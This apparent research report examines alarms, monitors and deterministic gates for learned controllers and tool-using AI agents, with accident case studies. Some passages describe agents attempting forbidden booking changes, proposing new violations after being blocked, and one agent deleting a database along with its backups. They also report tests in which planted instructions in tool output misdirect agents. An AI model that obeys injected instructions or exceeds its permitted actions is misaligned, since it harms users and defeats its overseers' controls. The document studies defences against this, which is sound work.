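Suppose engineers have recorded 99 situations that should have caused an alarm, and they set the alarm to sound at the fifth-lowest of their scores or above. If the next unsafe case resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions, from below all 99 recorded scores to above them all. The alarm misses it only in the lowest five positions, so the miss rate is at most 5%. In general, setting the threshold at the k-th lowest of N scores limits the miss rate to at most k/(N + 1).

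With 99 recorded cases, setting the threshold at the lowest recorded score certifies a miss rate of 1%. Certifying a lower rate causes too many false alarms to be useful. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove that if an alarm uses only the ranking of scores and has a certified miss rate of ε, it must go off in at least a fraction 1 − (N + 1)ε of safe situations, where N is the number of recorded cases. With 99 cases, certifying 0.5% therefore means false alarms in at least half of safe situations, and certifying 0.1% means false alarms in at least 90%.

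The limit on misses holds however poor the score is, because a poor score only causes more false alarms. But the limit applies to the average miss rate over all the sets of 99 cases the engineers might have collected. If the cases are independent, there is about a one in ten chance that the threshold from their set misses more than 8%.

The guarantee depends on future unsafe cases resembling the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested this by calibrating an alarm for a 5% miss rate in a simulated room with pillars. When all the recorded crashes came from flights that started in one half of the room, the miss rate rose as more new flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix of new flights. The guarantee can therefore hold when the proportions of different failures change somewhat,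 but an alarm may miss a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

Changing the controller can break the assumption too. Feldman and colleagues made the drone's planner treat the learned danger region as an obstacle. The drone still crashed in 32% of 50 runs, down from 52%, and the crashes moved to corners that the region did not cover. Crashes fell to 14% when they left the planner unchanged and switched to a backup when its plan entered the region.

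Even a valid 5% limit on misses applies to each unsafe case separately. Luo and colleagues point out that misses may be correlated, which matters little to one driver but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation in two driving datasets, though a rare event such as a sudden snowstorm could still affect many cars at once.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of faults but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. In a million hours:

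- There are 100 hours with a fault, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- There are 999,900 normal hours, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about one in a hundred, are real. Catching every fault would hardly change that share. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 hours.

An operator of this system would get an alarm about every four days and a real one about every 14 months. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time, which makes it hard to keep investigating carefully. The F-16 pilot who expected colleagues to switch off a collision-avoidance system after one unnecessary recovery was describing a similar problem. The same calculation applies to models that judge software agents' tool calls.

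An automatic fallback doesn't get tired, but its needless interventions can cause harm. A car that stops on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind. Suppose each fault causes one accident unless the monitor detects it and triggers the fallback. The fallback then prevents 99 accidents in a million hours but also intervenes needlessly 9,999 times. If more than about one in 100 of those needless interventions causes an equally severe accident, the monitor does more harm than good.

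Requiring a second monitor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If both monitors have the same error rates and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about 100 in a million hours, and the pair still catches 98 of the 100 faults. About half of the alarms are then real. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because fog could confuse both monitors at once. Waiting for the second monitor to agree also takes time.

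### Leaving time to act

An alarm is useful only if there is time to detect the problem, decide what to do and complete the safe manoeuvre before harm would have become unavoidable without the alarm.

Statistical monitors can easily exceed this limit. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor needed 29 to 52 observations for badly corrupted models, which would take about three to five seconds at ten observations per second. In that time, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers roughly 60 to 100 metres, more than the 40 metres it needs to stop. Such a monitor could warn an engineer that a model is out of date, but it would be too slow to rely on for emergency braking.

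Some faults have no maximum detection delay. Bollig gives examples in which the fault is hidden and the monitor can only observe its effects. In one system, a visible sign always appears two steps after the fault, so an engineer can allow for the delay. In another, the sign always appears eventually but may take any number of steps. The monitor will detect every fault in both systems, but in the second an engineer can't guarantee that a backup will have time to respond.

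Average detection times can hide warnings that come too late for a backup to work. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) averages detection time over only the failures that the monitor catches, so a monitor that catches only the obvious ones can appear fast. *ReAP* (2026) uses a combined score that rewards early warnings and penalises misses and false alarms. Neither measure shows whether a particular backup would have had time to work, which depends on the machine and the manoeuvre.

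Engineers can train the alarm to sound earlier by changing how they collect the data. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the people labelling recordings stop a flight when a crash looks imminent, or mark a state several steps before the failure. The alarm will then raise more false alarms if many flights that look dangerous at that point would have recovered on their own.

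## Which rules can a deterministic gate enforce on a tool-using agent?

A gate has to decide whether to allow each tool call before it runs, whereas a monitor can raise an alarm after something has gone wrong. For some rules, no gate can always decide correctly. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory for ordinary programs two decades ago, and recent work extends it to agents whose actions cannot be undone.

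### Inputs and answers

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as a function that receives the proposed call, with the tool's name and arguments, and the history of calls that have already run. Blocked calls are not in this history because they had no effect. Many gates also read current records, for example to check whether a booking is refundable. The gate can allow the call, block it or substitute another one.

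A gate is *sound* if the agent can never break the rule, whatever actions it proposes. The gate is *transparent* if it never changes the behaviour of an agent that obeys the rule. Achieving both properties is harder than achieving either alone, because a gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. One of his examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule is an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program first reads a file, and then stops the program if it tries to send a message.

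Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has no information about the future, so it must base its decision on the run so far. If the run currently breaks a rule but could still correct the violation, the monitor has to stop it because the program might end at any moment, even though stopping it prevents the correction. Safety properties avoid this problem because their violations are permanent.

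A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

Schneider also considers a seller who must deliver a service after a customer pays. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

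### Monitors that hold actions back

Monitors can enforce more rules if they can delay actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert them later. Such a monitor can enforce the rule that a program that takes any action must eventually write an audit record. It holds back every action while letting the program continue as if each had succeeded, then releases them all when the program writes the record. If the program never writes it, none of its actions takes effect.

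With this method, the monitor can release actions only when everything the program has done so far satisfies the rule. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. The program obeys the rule, but some file is always open, so the monitor would never release its actions.

The program must also be able to continue without the real results. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. This is a serious limitation for agents because they usually need the result of one call to choose the next.

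### What a gate can enforce before irreversible actions

Ray's main theorem covers gates that must decide on each action immediately and cannot take it back. Such a gate can be both sound and transparent only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories still obey it. If both conditions hold, the gate can achieve this by tracking the history and blocking exactly the calls that would break the rule.

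A transparent gate cannot enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions breaks such a rule, even though the agent could still comply after any finite number of steps. The gate has to allow each step in the sequence, because a compliant agent might take the same steps up to that point, so it ends up allowing the whole sequence. Ray shows that letting the gate substitute actions or decide at random does not help.

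A daily transfer cap satisfies both conditions. Suppose that an agent may send each recipient at most $500 a day:

| Proposed transfer to Ana | Ana's total today if allowed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 | Allow |
| $250 | $550 | Block |
| $200 | $500 | Allow |

The gate needs a running total for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent cannot change. A gate with no memory would allow all three transfers, since each is below $500. The rule also has to match its author's intent. This one would let the agent send $500 to each of ten people, so an author who wants to limit the overall amount would need another running total.

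The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the first condition. If the gate allows a payment and no confirmation follows, the agent has broken the rule and the gate cannot recall the money. If the gate blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed it. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, unless the confirmation is a receipt that the recipient sends only after getting the money.

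An engineer can often replace such a rule with a similar safety property, for example "no payment without prior approval" or "no new payment until the last one is confirmed", although the second still permits one unconfirmed payment. Adding a one-hour deadline to the original rule also produces a safety property, but the gate can't enforce it because, like Schneider's monitor, the gate can't stop time from passing.

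A mistake in writing a rule could leave it unable to block anything, so engineers may also want to check for this in advance. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. If the counters only go up and each rule compares them with fixed numbers, a program can always do the check, though it may be slow. Daily caps and "send nothing after the user revokes access" are both rules of this simpler kind.

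### When a rule needs a judge

Ray's third example is the rule that an agent must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A gate can check the recipient against the list, but deciding whether the text contains personal data takes judgement. For example, a search for phone numbers and names would miss "your neighbour's biopsy came back clear".

The theorem still applies if the gate has a reliable way to determine whether the text contains personal data. In practice, a classifier or language model scores each email, and the gate blocks those that score above a threshold. The comparison is deterministic, but the score can be wrong. Lowering the threshold lets through fewer emails that contain personal data but blocks more that don't.

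The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the information available to a judge determines the lowest false-block rate it can achieve at any given miss rate. Combining several judges that all have the same information cannot lower this limit.

Telling the judge where an instruction came from can help. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same instruction. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders. A judge that received only the call could do no better than chance. With the source included, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised case as riskier in about 97% of pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56%.

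Keeping the miss rate low can mean blocking many ordinary requests. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 harmful ones, and used conformal calibration to set their thresholds. With a 10% limit on misses, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful requests but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. With a 5% limit, every judge blocked every request. Each calibration used only about 18 harmful requests, which is too few to certify a 5% miss rate even for a perfect judge.

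Even a low miss rate adds up over many calls, and calibration on ordinary traffic does not carry over to hostile input.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

After a block, an agent may give up, ask the user or try another way to do the same thing. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until an action is blocked. One then stops safely, while the other may propose a new violation. Recordings made without a gate look the same for both systems, so an engineer cannot use them to predict how well a gate will work.

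Ray also ran an agent with and without a gate on 389 tasks, each containing a planted instruction meant to misdirect the agent. A gate that used the 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 34 harmful outcomes, but five others occurred only with the gate. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate prevented 29 harmful outcomes, but 22 others occurred only with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ray takes the new failures as proof that the gates changed the agent's later behaviour.

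In a larger test of 949 runs per condition, the more effective gate reduced harmful outcomes from 45 to 4 but blocked 78% of the agent's calls. The share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

### An experiment with airline bookings

A gate that checks facts in a database avoids the judge's errors, and it can also help an agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. The agent's instructions included the airline's policy, but the booking tools did not enforce it. If the agent tried to cancel a ticket in violation of the policy, the tool cancelled it and reported no error.

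With the small model gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. An operator reading the transcript would have seen no sign of the failure.

The researchers added four gates, which blocked ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not read. Each gate was a short program that read the database, called no model, and gave the agent a reason when it blocked a tool call.

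| Agent and test | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2, 250 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate by 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2), and the repeat produced almost the same gain. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks with gates, compared with 8% without them.

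The gain for the stronger model, gpt-5.2, was slightly smaller at 10.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 20.8, and the researchers did not repeat the test. gpt-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates blocked calls in 43 of its 250 runs. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and current agents may attempt fewer forbidden changes.

Reddy and colleagues then compared each blocked call with a correct solution to the task. They also removed one gate at a time from a set of five, which included an extra gate for basic economy fares.

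| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

The paper concludes that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain, because its blocks were always correct and it was the only gate whose removal reduced success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, much less than the overall gain, so this part of the audit does not fully explain the result. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, and because it was deterministic like the others, it would make the same mistakes every time.

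The cancellation gate was most useful when customers lied, because it checked the booking record instead of relying on what they said. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without it succeeded in at most one of 16.

In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted solution. A gate can guarantee that a particular change does not happen, but the agent still has to find an acceptable alternative.

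The benefit of gates also depended on how many forbidden calls the tools already rejected. In a retail version of the benchmark, the tools rejected most of them. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks when gates were added, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

The main result comes from a single set of tasks, and the researchers wrote the gates for those same tasks. They did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked equally well. Some of the gain may have come from the gates' explanations of what to fix.

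### Languages for writing rules

Each airline gate was a separate program, but a rule language lets people write many rules in one short, readable form. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user. Other responses are to stop, to run a predefined action, or to have the model reconsider, which leaves the decision to the model.

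Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous requests in some categories. With them, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe requests fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the test included few risks they hadn't anticipated.

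Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model were less complete. They caught 87% of risky programs in a coding test and 71% of the robot's hazards, and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

Other languages cover sequences of calls. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call only if the history plus that call is the beginning of a permitted sequence, which is essentially the test in Ray's theorem. Sapien's rules can also include plain-language conditions evaluated by a language model. Using that model involves the same trade-off between misses and false blocks as using any other judge.

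### How much of a written policy can become code?

The best estimate comes from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which examines the policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%).

| Agent | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 |
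| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Most needed only a simple check of a call's arguments against the records, a fixed confirmation step or a standard reply. Five needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information. Order seems to matter more for agents that work directly on a computer. *ActPlane* (2026) examined 607 written policies that an operating system could enforce and found that 28% depended on earlier events.

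These percentages apply only to policies that state clear rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. Many gave no rules, and others used undefined words such as "unsafe". Language models also wrote most of the medical policy, so it may not resemble a hospital's own.

The requirements that fixed checks could not enforce were mostly about tone, invented information, the order of topics in a conversation, or common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot reliably determine whether a customer has asked. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A gate can enforce that rule, but it would also block compensation for a customer who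 writes "I want my money back".

### Translating policies automatically

Language models can now do much of the translation. For *ActPlane*, agents turned the 607 policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes, at about 3 cents per policy. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car assistant whose policy requires it to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The translated rule reads each window's position and produces a command to close each one that is above 20%.

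Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated Hong and colleagues' 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. One model wrote the rules, and a conventional program checked them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never apply. Other models then judged whether the code matched the policy's meaning, and the system used their judgments to revise the rules. Mondl and colleagues report that this covered much more of the policy than the 23 rules Hong and colleagues had coded by hand, but they do not say exactly how many of the 88 rules they covered. Hong and colleagues list 34 enforceable rules instead of 23 in the revised version of their study.

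Their main evidence is that the Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 replayed runs in which Hong and colleagues' own checks had found no violations. The rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a medical record.

A high block rate does not show that the blocks were right, because a gate that stopped every change would have scored 86 out of 86. Across all the recordings, the two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before each change. A recorded agent cannot respond to such a block by asking for confirmation, as a live one could. The test therefore shows that the rules are strict, but not whether an agent could work under them.

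### What the policy means and what the code checks

Mondl and colleagues publish their rules, so it is possible to compare some of them with the policy.

| Written policy | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Retrieve only what is needed | The call requests no more than 50 records |
| The user must confirm an allergy review before a prescription | An earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" |
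| Use patient data only for patient care | If the call states a purpose, it is "patient care" |
| If an entry looks like a duplicate, confirm that it is intended | The call does not repeat an earlier successful entry |

The first check would let an agent retrieve 40 records it did not need and block an agent that needed 60. The second might accept a message saying that nobody had checked for allergies. The third relies on the agent to state its purpose truthfully. The last is stricter than the policy, because it blocks a duplicate even if the user wants one. The translation also leaves out whole sections of the policy, such as those on clinical reasoning and refusing misuse, because the code could not check them.

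A rule may depend on facts that another component supplies. Cedar has no memory, so a separate program reads the history and supplies facts such as whether the user has confirmed a change. If that program is wrong, Cedar will apply the rule to incorrect information. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a system called VeriGuard, which verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model to fill in the code's inputs while the agent runs. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) notes that a check can enforce a rule only if the information it needs is available before the call executes.

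A gate can provably enforce its code even if the code does not express what its authors meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls checking for this mismatch an open research problem. Schneider raised the issue in 2000, using the rule against sending messages after reading a file. His automaton is correct only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program can send a message, some of which may be hard to find. He recommended deriving consequences from the formal rule or running it on test scenarios to look for results that the informal rule would not allow.

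## How do deterministic safety layers themselves fail?

A deterministic layer follows its rules even when the rules, or the data they use, are wrong. Investigators have documented this in two airliner crashes with the same cause and in two self-driving car crashes. The airliners had human pilots instead of a learned controller, but the layer's designers faced the same decisions about which sensors it would use, how much it could do and who would take over if it failed.

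### MCAS and the faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affect how the nose pitches at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with a flight-control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). According to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft, MCAS works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, MCAS pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moves at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation takes about nine seconds.

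The original MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after one of its sensors began giving false readings just after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people, according to The Daily World's *FAA calls for changes to how new planes are certified*.

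The false activations were much more dangerous because they could repeat. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch that adjusted the stabiliser, but releasing the switch also reset MCAS. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down again, by the same amount however far the stabiliser had already moved. Suppose each activation tilts the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse only 1 degree of it each time. After three rounds, the stabiliser is 4.5 degrees from its starting position. Eventually, pulling back on the control column is not enough to keep the nose up.

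The pilots' last resort was to switch off the stabiliser's motor. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes a crew that did this on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the motor after three automatic nose-down movements. When it was switched on again a few minutes later, the movements resumed almost immediately, so the captain switched it off for the rest of the flight. The captain did not report switching off the motor, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

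After the first crash, the FAA concluded from this earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could deal with it. One recovery was weak evidence for that, especially with a third pilot in the cockpit. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but preliminary findings that KNKT summarises indicate that they then found that adjusting the stabiliser by hand did not work.

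Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. In the Ethiopian crash, the readings reached 74.5 and 15.3 degrees, so this check would have prevented the activations. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and it must leave the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft with the column alone. The aircraft already had a warning message for sensor disagreement, but a software error meant it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

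### Tempe and the one-second pause

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second account of what the software did.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change made it disregard her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. The design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

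The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert. Uber had added the pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

After the pause, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

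Uber had also limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. The table gives rough estimates of what braking from that moment would have achieved, ignoring any mechanical delay in the brakes.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As happened | 39 mph |
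| Within both of Uber's limits | 30–35 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | About 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately, which police judged possible on that road | Car stops just short |

Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because the braking built up gradually and so was too weak, and the software was not allowed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for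 speeds up to 43 mph, which was about the car's speed at the time.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also found that Uber had done too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, and unnecessary braking could have caused more such crashes. The car could instead have begun braking moderately at once, then braked harder or released the brakes once the software had checked the hazard.

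After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to brake even when a collision was unavoidable. It also made Volvo's system available while its own was driving. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### San Francisco and the unsafe pull-over

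On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

This movement was a planned safety response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision-detection program determined whether the car should stay put or pull over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The program wrongly classed this collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over.

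Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, analyzed the crash and found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed (Cruise, 2024). The collision program used the tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where the impact had occurred. Just before impact, the laser sensors that supplied the tracking data could detect only the woman's raised leg, so her tracked position was wrong.

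The car's map contained another error, a mislabelled edge on the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, which met the requirement for a pull-over, but the error kept the program from accepting its position as a stopping place.

A simpler check, a fault monitor, ended the dragging by stopping the car when the woman's body made the wheels turn at different speeds. The monitor had no information that a person was there, but it did not depend on the object tracking that had failed. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

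Engineers call the intended result of a pull-over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which may not carry the lowest possible risk. Leaving the traffic lane usually makes another collision less likely, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's permission to move, because its recent data suggested that another vehicle had hit a pedestrian nearby and that its own software had then lost track of her. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

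### When one cause disables several layers

Cruise's collision program was separate from the software that planned the car's route through traffic, but both used the same object tracking. The result was a *common-cause failure*, in which poor tracking contributed to both the late braking before the impact and the wrong response after it.

Even a few shared causes of failure can remove most of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose each of two layers fails in one out of 1,000 dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million situations. If 10% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 situations, or 100 times as often. Even if only 1% do, they fail together about once in 90,000. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly change these figures.

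The PocketOS deletion shows the same problem in software, since one request destroyed both the database and its backups. The only copies that survived were the hosting company's off-site ones, which the agent could not reach.

### Remedies and their costs

The table gives a remedy for each type of failure in these cases.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | MCAS's single sensor | Compare several sensors | More hardware, and a layer that may switch off when they disagree |
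| Wrong rule | Uber's ban on hard braking when a crash was unavoidable | Test what the rule does when its goal is out of reach | More testing |
| Missing rule | No allowance for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Slow down for anything unexplained near the road | Slower journeys |
| Unsafe fallback | Cruise's pull-over | Confirm that the fallback is safe before starting it | Delays and blocked traffic |
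| Suppressed alarm | Uber's one-second pause | Respond mildly while checking | Some unnecessary braking |
| Shared cause | Cruise's object tracking | Separate sensors, computers and power | Money, weight and possible conflicts between layers |

When two redundant sensors disagree, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. MCAS therefore switches off when its sensors disagree, which is acceptable because the pilots can fly without it. Switching off a driverless car's emergency braking would be more dangerous, so the car might need three sensors and a rule that follows any two that agree. This rule does not help if the same repair shop has miscalibrated two of the three.

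Limiting a safety layer's authority limits the harm it causes when it is wrong. The FAA required such a limit for MCAS, whose repeated commands could overpower the pilots. But Uber's braking limits left the car unable to respond strongly enough to a real emergency. A designer has to weigh the danger of a false activation against the danger of a weak response.

**Independent power and computing.** A separate computer with its own power supply can keep a safety layer running when the main computer fails. But if two independent systems control the same brakes, they need a rule for resolving conflicts. Uber avoided the problem by switching one system off. The brakes could instead follow the stronger command, but the car would then brake for false alarms from either system.

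Fault injection means deliberately feeding a system false readings or disabling parts of it during tests. Boeing's engineers could have found that MCAS kept reactivating if they had held an angle-of-attack reading too high while pilots in a simulator tried to recover. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. Testing combinations of faults soon takes a lot of work. A system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the result of each may depend on what the machine is doing.

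Human backup works poorly for faults that develop within seconds. The FAA now requires that continued safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew completes a procedure. To meet this requirement, Boeing added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight-control computers and shuts down faulty stabiliser commands. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours over 22 months reviewing the redesign of MCAS and related systems, which suggests that checking even a fairly narrow set of automatic functions can take a great deal of work.

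### Can engineers find the faults in time?

These cases give some support to the argument that failures in fixed rules are easier to find and correct than those in a neural network. Investigators traced each accident to particular inputs and rules, which developers could then change, whereas retraining a neural network to remove one error might change its behaviour in other situations. The FAA's review also found a rare failure in the 737 MAX's flight-control computers that was separate from the sensor fault in the crashes. Cruise had an update ready within a month and said the update would have kept the car still in the October crash.

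But all of these corrections came after people had died or been seriously injured. Some of the faults should have been easy to anticipate, since sensors break and people often cross roads away from crosswalks. A careful review could have found these faults without predicting the exact accident.

The Cruise crash was harder to foresee. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through such a collision. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of such a collision over that distance is about 5% to 39%, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault.

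City streets also produce far more kinds of situation than MCAS had to handle, too many to write a rule for each. Engineers can partly avoid this problem with rules that do not depend on recognising the exact situation. For example, "after any collision, stay still until a person has checked" would have prevented the dragging even if nobody had imagined that particular crash. But this rule would also stop the car after every minor scrape. A car stopped after a collision may be hit by another vehicle, and San Francisco officials had already clashed with Cruise over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

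## Which decisions should be left to deterministic systems?

A deterministic component is not automatically the safer choice. In the accidents involving MCAS, Uber and Cruise, fixed rules did harm because they used bad data or did not suit the situation. Whether a deterministic component is safer depends mainly on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is, whether someone can state and check the rule, and whether a safe default exists for cases the component cannot decide.

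| Decision | Harm from an error | Time | Can the rule be stated? | Safe default | Best decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fuel to an overheating boiler | Explosion | Seconds | Yes, as a temperature limit | Fuel off | Fixed rule |
| Release a large payment | Money that may never come back | Hours | Partly: amount, payee, recorded approval | Hold the payment | Fixed rule, then a person |
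| Choose cooling settings within set limits | Some wasted energy | Minutes | No | Conventional settings | Learned controller |
| Judge whether symptoms are urgent | Possibly death | Minutes to hours | Only roughly | Refer to a clinician | Person |

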